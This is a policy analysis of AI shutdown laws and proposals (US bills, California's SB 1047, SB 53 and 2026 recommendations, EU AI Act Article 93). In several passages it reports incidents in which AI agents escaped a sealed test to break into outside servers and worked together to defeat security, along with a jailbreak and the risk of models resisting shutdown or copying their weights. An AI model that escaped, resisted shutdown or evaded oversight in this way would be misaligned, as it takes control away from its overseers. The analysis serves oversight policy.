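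- **A permanent ban on superintelligence.** Nobody may develop or deploy it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds acquiring and distributing it to the list.
- **A ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics".** Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.
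- **A temporary pause on advanced AI development.** It lasts until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has set safety rules.
- **Federal approval after the pause.** Companies would submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before deploying it to the public.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Tom's Guide reports that the restrictions on advanced systems apply to those that meet "certain technical requirements". The sponsors' press releases do not state these requirements, so readers cannot tell from the releases alone which development counts as advanced.

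The bans apply to any "person or entity", which includes universities, foreign companies operating in the United States and people working at home. They bind more people and organisations than any other bill or order described so far, and carry the heaviest penalties. A company could lose its authorisation to operate, and certain decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

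### A definition that changed in three weeks

Sanders and Casar narrowed their description of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary, included any system able to "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. The press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" and doesn't mention matching human performance or easy modification.

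The change could decide whether the ban applies to a product already on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on the day the sponsors announced the bill, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that equals human reasoning. If Brockman was right, Astra arguably met the earlier definition, but the later one would not ban a model that only equals people.

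The later version still doesn't specify which humans to compare the model with. A system can easily beat the average adult at tax law, chemistry and translation and still do worse than a specialist in each. The ban could therefore cover some current models if the standard is the average adult, but only systems that don't exist yet if the standard is a specialist in each field.

A second part of the definition covers any system with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", including by overthrowing the federal government. A system that was exceptionally good at designing viruses might qualify even if it was poor at everything else.

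Both parts are capability definitions, so a developer may already have broken the ban by the time a test reveals the ability. The bill's review of plans before development would help, since officials could object before training began. The government would also learn which companies to watch, which Kwon and Casper say regulators don't know. But a developer might not submit a plan if it did not consider its next model advanced.

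The sponsors would have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The AI Kill Switch Act instead requires a company to preserve a model's weights after an order, which helps investigators find out what went wrong. Destroying the weights prevents anyone from stealing or restarting the model, provided no other copy exists.

### Models already in service

During a pause on development, a developer can keep running a finished model for customers, and apparently for its own staff. In July such a pause would have stopped the training of IM1's successor. The bill's public descriptions don't make clear whether it would also have stopped the test in which IM1 escaped, because evaluating a finished research model could count as either developing it or using it.

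The pause could also stop developers from fixing dangerous models. If a released model starts attacking other systems, its developer may want to remove the behaviour through further training, which is development in the ordinary sense of the word. The new department is supposed to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but the pause is meant to begin before the department is running. An exception for safety training in a secure environment, like the one OpenAI made in August, would solve this.

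The ban on precursor characteristics is much more likely to affect models in use. Read literally, it covers even a chatbot that bluffs at poker, because the chatbot can deceive humans, and arguably an agent that rewrites its own instructions, because the agent modifies its own functions. Casar's statement on 23 September added the capacity for AI "to develop new AI instead of humans", a clause that might cover some of the in-house systems that the pause misses.

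It is unclear whether a model that can subvert shutdown commands would have to stop or only lose that ability. On 3 September, the sponsors included such systems in the ban itself, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The later press release instead lists the ability, along with unauthorised cyberattacks, among those whose removal the department would supervise. Removal is the narrower remedy, and customers could keep their service if the developer removed the ability quickly. Tom's Guide reports that the department could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative.

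The same article concludes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. That seems right, but the bill might still force companies to withdraw the strongest ones. A company might also withdraw a model that the law allows, much as Anthropic cut off Americans in June. An executive who risked prison over a phrase like "deceive humans" would have at least as much reason to be cautious as Anthropic did.

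### Sale against development

The main argument for regulating development is that a model can do harm before anyone sells it, as the intrusion in July showed. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders adds that companies once accepted this. Meta promised to "stop development" if it could not operate its technology safely, OpenAI promised to "halt further development", and Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay deployment. The bill would make something like those promises binding.

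A rule based on sale is easier to enforce because sales leave contracts and invoices, the seller is usually easy to locate, and a court doesn't have to decide how intelligent the product is. The rule also doesn't restrict research. But it covers only products, and the most capable model is often one that its developer hasn't released yet.

Stopping development is more disruptive, because it halts useful training along with dangerous training. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Their objection is reasonable, since the pause would not bind a laboratory in China that sold nothing in the United States. The bill directs the government to seek agreements and to use measures such as export controls, but the American pause would not depend on them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance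 for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

The pause also has no fixed end date. An administration that opposed AI regulation could prolong the pause by never setting up the department, even though it would probably want the pause to end. This would not happen if the pause expired on a set date unless Congress renewed it.

Both bills could cover the finished internal model with fairly small changes. Kennedy could require a switch before anyone sells, gives away or uses an advanced model. Sanders and Casar could require approval before internal use as well as public deployment.

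Neither bill seems likely to pass before this Congress ends. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the Sanders–Casar bill as unlikely to pass, although several employees of AI companies have endorsed it. Paul's objection blocked only the fast route for Kennedy's bill, which could still go through committee.

### Results for the eight test systems

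The table shows what each bill would reach if it became law and worked as its sponsors describe. For Kennedy's bill, "reached" means only that a company must be able to stop the system.

| Test system | AI Emergency Button Act | Sanders–Casar: pause on development | Sanders–Casar: bans on capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flagship sold as hosted access | Reached | Missed; only its successors stop | Possibly reached, depending on how broadly "deceive" and similar terms apply |
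| 2. The same model on a cloud service | Reached, though it is unclear whether the developer or the host must provide the switch | Missed | Same as the flagship |
| 3. Stronger unreleased internal model | Missed: no sale | Missed once finished | Reached if it has a banned ability, such as developing new AI |
| 4. Model still in training | Missed | Reached if it counts as advanced | Hard to apply before test results exist |
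| 5. Model under test on outside systems | Missed if unsold | Undecided: testing may or may not count as development | Probably reached, at least by an order to remove the ability |
| 6. Customer's derivative | Reached on the developer's machines; a separate model only if advanced and sold | Undecided: depends on whether the further training counts as advanced development | Reached if it has a banned ability |
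| 7. Open-weight copies | Missed if given away | Missed: the copies already exist | Reached on paper within the United States, but hard to enforce |
| 8. Older or rival model | Reached if sold in the United States | Missed if finished | Reached if it has the same banned ability and is within American jurisdiction |

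## California, from SB 1047 to the November 2026 recommendations

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which required the developer of a very large model to be able to stop it during and after training, whether or not anyone outside the company used it. The bill therefore covered models that nobody sells, which Kennedy's bill would miss, and finished models, which the Sanders–Casar pause would miss. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which contains no shutdown requirement. In November 2026 his administration recommended that the state gain the power to order shutdowns.

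### What a full shutdown had to stop

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defines a "full shutdown" as "the cessation of operation" of three things:

- the training of a covered model;
- a covered model that a developer controls;
- all covered model derivatives that a developer controls.

SB 1047 required the developer to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, and to have that ability before training started. Whether the duty applied therefore depended on the planned size of the training run, so a half-trained model was not exempt. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, leaves it unclear whether an order could halt pretraining.

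The definition didn't mention sales or customers, so it covered internal deployment too. It also covered testing. A separate part of the bill banned using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, but exempted "training or reasonable evaluation". The shutdown requirement had no such exemption. Under SB 1047, OpenAI could probably have run its July 2026 evaluation, but it would have needed a way to stop the agents promptly.

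The bill left the decision to use the switch mostly with the company. Each developer had to describe in a written safety protocol the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown. No official could order one directly, though the attorney general could sue a developer that broke the law and ask a court to intervene. A developer carrying out a shutdown had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act leaves that risk to the rule on technical capabilities, so SB 1047 gave dependent services slightly more protection at the time of a shutdown.

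One weakness was that the bill required the ability to carry out a "full" shutdown but not a partial one. A company that could only stop everything at once would have complied. If one test went wrong, its managers would have had to choose between letting the test run and cutting off every customer, which would have given them a good reason to hesitate.

### Copies outside the developer's control

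Earlier drafts reached further. In the California Legislature's draft of 5 June 2024, a full shutdown included "all copies and derivative models" on any computer or storage device held by the original developer or by the operator of a large computing cluster, including rented machines. The wording it replaced covered devices held by any "person".

Supporters of open-weight models objected that no developer could stop every copy of a model after publishing its weights. A legal duty to be able to do so would therefore have effectively banned publishing any model above the threshold. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, also argued in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on software that somebody else might delete.

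The June draft addressed this with an exception for licences that were neither granted at the licensor's discretion nor separately negotiated between the parties. That describes an open-source licence, which anyone may take up on the same terms. It may also describe a chatbot's standard terms, which customers accept with one click. A developer could have argued that the exception covered its ordinary hosted service, although the developer could usually refuse or close an account, which suggests some discretion.

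The final text dropped the exception and limited the duty to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". This was simpler and removed the risk of accidentally exempting hosted access. But the duty no longer covered stolen copies or copies that a model had made of itself on somebody else's machines, which are among those an emergency order would most need to stop.

SB 1047 did not define control, so it was unclear whether a developer controlled copies of its model hosted in the cloud. Anthropic got Amazon to revoke Fable 5 within hours in June 2026, so it seems to have had control through its contract. A host that had bought a permanent licence to the weights might be able to refuse. The bill partly covered this case by requiring operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut off the resources a customer used to train or run models, if the customer was using enough computing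 to train a covered model.

The narrowing was probably right. Imposing a shutdown duty that nobody could perform would have been a poor way to ban publication, and SB 1047 already dealt with publication more directly by forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers therefore had to assess the risk before release, while they still held the only copy. If a developer misjudged the risk and published the model, the shutdown requirement did not cover the copies other people then held.

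### Thresholds for models and derivatives

SB 1047 covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The AI Kill Switch Act uses only the cost threshold.

Whether the compute threshold or the cost threshold determined coverage depended on the price of chips. If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40 per cent of its capacity, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million, so a model that met the compute threshold also met the cost threshold. At $1 an hour, the same operations cost about $69 million, and a model could use 1.4 × 10^26 operations and still fall outside the bill.

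Under SB 1047, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the computing threshold by regulation from 2027, but not the $100 million minimum training cost. It therefore could not have extended the bill to a model that cost less to train, however dangerous the model was.

Under the bill, fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, produced a new covered model. Whoever did the fine-tuning became its developer and had to be able to shut it down. A copy with less fine-tuning remained a derivative, and the original developer had to be able to shut it down only if that developer still controlled the copy.

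The June draft had set this threshold at 25 per cent of the computing used to train the original model, while the final text used a fixed number. The two rules give similar results for a model trained with 10^26 operations. For larger models, the final text made heavy customisers responsible sooner. With a model trained with 10^27 operations, a customer could have used about eight times as much computing under the June rule before becoming responsible for the result.

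The final text also contained an apparent drafting error. It counted a lightly tuned copy as a derivative only if the tuning cost more than $10 million, so the clause, read literally, excluded a copy that a customer had adapted for $50,000. The error might have made little difference, because another clause covered any copy "combined with other software", which describes nearly every commercial product.

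A separate model trained on the flagship's answers was not a copy, so the final bill covered it only if it was large enough by itself. The June draft might have gone further, because it excluded "entirely independently trained" models from its definition of derivatives, and a model that learned from another model's answers is arguably not independent.

### Whether size was the wrong measure

Newsom argued in his veto message that SB 1047 could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models might become at least as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. He also objected that it imposed strict rules on even basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions.

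Later events partly support this. In Anthropic's tests after the June order, the small model Haiku 4.5 reproduced the exploit that had alarmed officials. A law that covered only the largest models could have stopped Fable 5 while leaving Haiku 4.5 running.

But this argument supports covering some small models as well, and only weakly supports leaving out the large ones. OpenAI's IM1, which did most of the damage in July, was comparable in scale to the company's flagship. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned after the veto, favoured compute as a first filter, followed by other measures of risk. SB 1047 could have followed that approach if the agency had been able to add any model that tests showed to be dangerous, but the bill's $100 million minimum ruled out models that cost less.

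Newsom's second objection applies better to deployed products than to models inside laboratories. A chatbot that helps with homework is a low-risk use of a large model, and a rule based on use would rightly exempt it. OpenAI's agents were not deployed in any setting when they broke into Hugging Face, so a rule based on where a model is deployed would not have covered them.

In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the bill he had vetoed, SB 1047. SB 53 requires much less of the companies it covers, which may explain why he no longer considered the threshold a reason for a veto.

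### What SB 53 reveals about internal use

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes its approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

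The law covers internal deployment more directly than most laws do. It applies here to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. Its published safety framework must also explain how it manages those risks, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

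This gives the state some of the information that Kwon and Casper say regulators lack. But the summary covers only what the company has assessed, and it can be months old. OpenAI began training IM1 in May 2026, so a quarterly summary might not have mentioned the model before the July intrusion. A laboratory with a very capable model and little revenue does not have to send summaries.

If a summary revealed a serious danger, SB 53 would not let the state stop the model, so the state would have to act under another law. SB 53 also does not require the developer to have a shutdown switch.

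Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office accused the company of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. His office called this a public nuisance and a breach of the law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. That law applies to any business, so the state did not have to show that IM1 was a released product or had used a certain amount of computing. Courts can also issue injunctions under it, which might extend to a kind of testing. But the suit came four months after the intrusion, so it is not much use in an emergency.

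### The November 2026 recommendations

In September 2026 Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), whose preamble cites AI agents that had worked together to defeat companies' security protocols. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that the order revived the kill switch Newsom had vetoed in 2024. The order led to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that the Government Operations Agency wrote in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The report is dated 16 November and was released two days later.

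The report only makes recommendations, and California still has no power to order a model shut down in this way. CalMatters reported that lawmakers could not introduce bills to carry out the recommendations until they returned on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to work with lawmakers to put "real shutdown authority into law".

Accounts differ on which companies the standards would cover. The California governor's 2026 press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, promises baseline standards for "all AI developers". In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and supports the plan, describes standards for every large frontier company. CalMatters describes the duty to demonstrate a shutdown as applying to developers of large AI systems. The narrower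 version is more plausible, since a small firm that builds on somebody else's model cannot switch that model off.

The public summaries do not give a new compute threshold. If lawmakers reuse SB 53's definitions, the shutdown power would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations by companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It would miss laboratories without revenue, as SB 53 does, and that gap would matter more in an emergency. Lawmakers could avoid this by keeping the revenue threshold for paperwork and dropping it for shutdown orders.

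Each company would need a tested plan for containing its models. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* that these plans would include stopping training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access, in coordination with cloud providers. Independent evaluators would also check models throughout training, development and deployment. The plans clearly cover training and appear to cover internal agents.

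It is less certain that a state order could demand everything in a company's plan. The California governor's release refers to an immediate shutdown of "dangerous systems", which may or may not include a half-trained model. The sensible approach would be to let the state order any step in the company's own plan. A bill could do that in one sentence and borrow SB 1047's definition to make sure it covered training.

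Wiblin adds that companies would have to look for ways a shutdown could fail. The model might resist or copy its weights elsewhere, or outsiders might get into the shutdown controls. This would improve on SB 1047, which required a shutdown capability but not tests of this kind.

### When the state could step in

The state could order a halt on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency. The developer would have the first chance to act, and the state could intervene only if that failed.

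Accounts of this last condition differ in a way that could change the power's reach. Wiblin says it is met when a company "isn't already acting", and CalMatters when a company refuses to act. Al Bayan also includes a company that is unable to contain the danger. If a developer suspended one customer's account while the same agents kept attacking from other accounts, it would be acting but failing to stop the attack, and only Al Bayan's version would clearly let the state step in. A bill should use that version so that the power covers companies that lose control despite their best efforts.

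Under any version, the condition would often prevent a state order in cases like those of 2026. OpenAI began stopping work as soon as it discovered its agents' connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, so the state would have had little reason to intervene after that. Before then, nobody knew which company the state should order to stop. In June, Anthropic at first refused to withdraw Fable 5, but California would still have needed compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the jailbreak report was weak evidence of one.

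Faster reporting would help with the next incident of this kind. Companies would have 48 hours to report most serious incidents, down from 15 days, and 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent. Wiblin reports that they would have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. Evaluators would give the state their unredacted findings, so the state would not depend only on the company for information. The evaluators' independence is not guaranteed, though. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told state senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. One recommendation is that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies itself.

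Any order would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and the state would have to lift it once the imminent danger had passed. This limit is stricter than the AI Kill Switch Act's requirement that an order be "proportionate". Under California's limit, officials facing the Fable 5 jailbreak would have had to consider blocking the technique before cutting off all users. If one training environment was teaching a model to attack other computers, they could stop that environment and let the rest of the training continue.

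The rule depends on what officials know. An official who has never heard of IM1 cannot tell whether isolating it would be enough, and in the first hours of an emergency the company may not know either. A court could later find a broad order unlawful because hindsight showed that a smaller step would have worked. It would be fairer to judge the order by what officials could reasonably have known when they gave it, and to require them to narrow it as they learn more.

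The order would take effect immediately and stay in force during court review unless the developer persuaded the court to suspend it. According to Al Bayan, the report also treats a complete shutdown as a last resort and acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. The recommendations are therefore close to SB 1047 on open-weight copies.

### Limits on AI that develops AI

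The recommendations would also let the state limit recursive self-improvement. According to Wiblin, companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. If the state judged the risk unacceptable, it could cap that share.

This control is defined by workload alone. It could slow a dangerous kind of internal work without switching off any model or interrupting customers' service. No shutdown bill so far offers that option.

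A percentage cap, however, lets a company do more AI-run research as it adds chips. Under a 10 per cent cap, a company with 100,000 chips could use 10,000 for AI-run research. If it bought another 100,000, it could use 20,000 and still comply. A state that wanted to hold the pace steady would have to lower the cap as the company grew, or set a limit in chip-hours.

Deciding what to count is harder. Suppose an AI agent uses 1 per cent of a company's chips to plan an experiment and then starts a training run that uses 30 per cent. The company is well under a 10 per cent cap if the law counts only the agent's own computing, but far over it if the law also counts the run. The Governor of California's release describes recursive self-improvement as happening "without human input", so a company could arguably avoid that description by having a manager approve each run with one click. Wiblin also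 warns that companies could relabel their work unless the law defines AI research carefully.

The cap may be dropped during drafting. Wiblin notes that Becerra's list of the proposals he welcomed included the shutdown power but not the cap.

Timing is another difficulty, because a law that California passes in 2027 would normally not take effect until January 2028. Lawmakers could make it effective on signature, but that needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

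### Users outside California

OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, but most of their users and many of the machines that run their models are outside California. Whether California can order them to stop serving a model to a hospital in Ohio depends on the US Constitution, which limits a state's power to regulate commerce beyond its borders.

SB 1047's main definitions covered any "person" that trained a covered model, without saying where. California courts presume that a state law does not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly intends it to, so a developer in Texas would have had a good argument that the bill did not bind it. Wiblin expects that the new rules could apply, within limits, to companies that do business in California as well as those based there. He lists territorial overreach among the most likely grounds for a lawsuit, along with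 free speech and, for the shutdown power, due process.

The nearest precedent is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court upheld a California law that bars the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs. The court refused to strike down a state law merely because it has large effects elsewhere. But the California law regulated sales inside the state, and it left farmers free to sell pork that didn't meet its standard in other states.

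An AI order modelled on that law would require a developer to stop serving people in California. It would be the easiest to defend in court, and a provider could apply it approximately, based on users' locations. But it would be nearly useless against a dangerous agent, because someone in Nevada could keep using the agent and it could attack a water company in Los Angeles.

Ordering a San Francisco company to stop its model everywhere would be much more effective. California could argue that it was regulating a local company's decisions, many of them made in the state, and preventing a catastrophe that would probably hurt Californians too. The company would answer that one state was switching off a service for the whole country. The state's argument seems stronger for training and internal use, where no customer in another state loses a service. It is weaker for a flagship model with millions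 of users elsewhere, though the least-restrictive-measure rule would help by keeping such orders rare and short.

California would have the most trouble defending an order that covered users in other states if the developer had no staff or machines in California. The state could probably make the developer stop serving Californians, but it may not be able to require more.

Developers could not quickly avoid California's rules by leaving because, as Wiblin points out, they could not move all their researchers out of the state within months. Over several years they could move some of the most sensitive work, which is a reason to prefer a federal law with similar definitions. Congress could also override California's rules, but Wiblin considers that increasingly unlikely.

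### Results for the eight test systems

The table assumes that each set of rules is in force, that the developer is a large Californian company, and that the system has just caused serious harm. Under SB 1047, "reached" means the developer had to be able to stop the system. Under the recommendations, it means the state could order a stop if the danger was catastrophic and the developer had failed to contain it.

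| Test system | SB 1047, final text | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Flagship sold as hosted access | Reached | Reached, with milder measures first; a stop for users in other states is open to challenge |
| 2. The same model on a cloud service | Probably reached, through the developer's control or the cluster operator's own duty | Probably reached: containment plans would involve cloud providers |
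| 3. Stronger unreleased internal model | Reached | Apparently reached |
| 4. Model still in training | Reached: the definition names training | Probably reached: containment plans would include stopping training |
| 5. Model under test on outside systems | Reached: the shutdown requirement had no exemption for tests | Apparently reached, though an intrusion like July's may not be catastrophic enough |
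| 6. Customer's derivative | Reached if the developer controlled it; heavy fine-tuning moved the duty to the customer; a separate distilled model missed unless large enough itself | Undecided for separate models; probably reached on the developer's machines |
| 7. Open-weight copies | Missed once they left the developer's control | Mostly missed: the report concedes that outside copies are hard to disable |
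| 8. Older or rival model | Missed if training began before the law took effect; otherwise reached if over both thresholds | Missed unless it poses an imminent danger of its own |

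## The European Union's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

The European Union already has a narrower version of the power that California's officials recommended in November 2026. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to make a company restrict an AI model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. The power comes from Article 93 of the AI Act, the EU's general 2024 law on AI. No American bill that would create a comparable power has become law.

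Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, Article 93 does not require an incident. But it applies to models that a company has "placed on the market" in the EU, a phrase from product safety law that is easy to apply to a chatbot but hard to apply to a model inside a laboratory.

### From a dialogue to a recall

The Commission acts through its AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets it require a provider (the company that develops a model and markets it under its own name) to hand over documents and other information by a set date. The AI Office can evaluate a model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, large-scale harm from the most capable models). The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint outside experts.

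The European Commission's *Article 93* lists what the Commission may then request, "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

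Of the measures the Commission can request under Article 93, only risk mitigations, such as a better filter, depend on an evaluation. Read literally, the article would let the Commission request a recall without testing the model first. The drafters may not have intended this, and a court would probably want solid evidence that a recall was necessary. The literal reading would be useful in an emergency, because evaluations take time and Article 93 contains no fast procedure.

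Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that doesn't comply with a request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so compliance isn't voluntary. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, that is €1.2 billion. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that defied an order would owe a similar sum in penalties after a little over two months.

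If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can also settle the case by making the offer binding. Anthropic made similar promises before it restored Fable 5 in July.

The European Commission describes informal compliance dialogues as its preferred first step, and it has held them with developers since 2025. As far as public sources show, it has not yet requested a restriction, withdrawal or recall under Article 93. The Fable 5 order and the Hugging Face intrusion both came before the power took effect. OpenAI's September incident came afterwards, but it occurred during a training run, which the Act largely does not regulate.

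### What the three measures mean in practice

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, which are products built around a model, but not for models themselves. Under Article 3, withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply. Recalling it means getting it back from the businesses that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. The difference is obvious with a faulty toaster, since a withdrawal removes it from shops and a recall also retrieves those already in people's kitchens.

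Withdrawal and recall are hard to tell apart for a hosted model, because the customer has nothing to send back. Suppose a company in Lyon has a one-year contract for a chatbot. If each answer counts as a new supply, a withdrawal cuts the company off immediately. If the supply took place when the company signed the contract, a withdrawal only stops new sales, and the Commission needs a recall to end the company's access. The Commission could avoid this dispute by stating in its request what happens to existing customers.

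Restricting a hosted model is more flexible. The provider could limit access to vetted organisations, as the Commerce Department's second letter did with Mythos 5, or sell the model without the tools that make it dangerous.

For a downloadable model, a restriction might mean checking people's identities before they get the file, and a withdrawal would mean taking down the download page. A recall would amount to asking people to delete their copies, since the developer can't disable them. Article 93 binds only providers, so it puts no duty on someone in Lyon who already has the weights.

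A developer's licence could require users to stop using the model after a recall, though this would depend on users complying. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that a licence normally loses its open-source status under the Act if it limits people's freedom to use, change or share the model, though the Commission accepts reasonable safety terms. Providers of systemic-risk models get no open-source exemptions, so they would lose little under the Act by adding such a clause.

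All three measures apply to the European market, so the provider could keep serving everybody else. It could comply by blocking access from Europe, which is much easier than sorting users by nationality. But as with a stop limited to California, people elsewhere could still use the model against targets in Europe.

### What counts as placing a model on the market

Article 3 defines "placing on the market" as first making a model available on the EU market. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The Act therefore covers free models, which Kennedy's bill might miss, and it applies wherever the provider is located.

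The Commission explained how it interprets these terms in guidelines of 18 July 2025. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the guidelines are not binding but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can place a model on the market through an API, a download, a cloud service or an app that contains it.

When a cloud company resells a model under the developer's name, the developer normally remains the provider. The Commission would send its request to the developer, which would have to get the cloud company to comply, as Anthropic did with Amazon in June 2026.

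### Thresholds and the one-third rule

Under the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That much computing would cost about $139,000 on H100 chips priced at $2 an hour and running at 40 per cent of capacity. The threshold is only an indicator, so a model above it that could do nothing except check prescriptions would probably not count as general-purpose.

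Article 93 does not limit withdrawal to systemic-risk models, so the Commission can reach much smaller models than the American bills would. Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, which could reproduce the Fable 5 exploit, was almost certainly trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations, the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk. The provider may argue that its model doesn't, and the Commission may designate a model trained with less compute if it is equally capable. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Kwon and Casper describe the problem that regulators don't know which companies to ask. The notification rule partly solves this, because the Commission can learn of a model while it is still in training. A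 developer that never meant to release the model could still argue that the Act's research exclusions exempt it from notifying the Commission.

Under a separate rule in the guidelines, a customer that changes a model becomes a provider if the change significantly affects what the model can do or its risk. A change is expected to be significant when it takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

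Suppose a developer trained its flagship model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and a bank adapts it with another 5 × 10^24. The bank does not become a provider, because it is far below the threshold of one third of the original computing, or 10^26 operations. Reaching that threshold would cost about $139 million in computing. SB 1047 would have made the bank responsible at a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $42 million.

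The result changes if the bank cannot know or estimate how much computing the developer used. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that, for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is then a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The bank's 5 × 10^24 exceeds this, so the bank becomes a provider rather than a customer because the developer kept its figure secret, even though the adapted model is the same either way.

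Orrick adds that the guidelines don't say whether several smaller changes count together, and advises companies to keep a running total. A customer that exceeds the threshold must document only its own changes. But if the original model had systemic risk, the new model is presumed to have it too, and the customer must assess and reduce that risk.

If a customer's changes fall below the threshold, Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible for the model, unless the customer markets it under its own name. The Act does not oblige the customer to tell the provider what it has changed, so Orrick recommends contracts with reporting duties and audit rights. In a recall, the provider can switch off a version that runs on its own servers, but it can stop one on the customer's machines only if the contract allows it. The Commission can't use Article 93 against a customer that is not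 itself a provider.

Whoever trains a separate model on the flagship's answers is that model's provider from the start, not a modifier of the flagship. The Act will often cover the new model once it reaches the European market, because the threshold is low, at 10^23 floating-point operations of training compute. SB 1047 would not have covered most such models.

### Research, testing and training

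Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Together, these provisions put most training runs and most tests of unreleased models outside the Commission's powers.

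The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". After the July intrusion, the Commission might have argued that agents running code on Hugging Face's servers met that description, but OpenAI would have had the stronger argument. Article 3(57) defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, conducted outside a laboratory to gather data. OpenAI had meant its test to stay sealed off from the internet, so the agents' escape was not a planned trial outside a laboratory.

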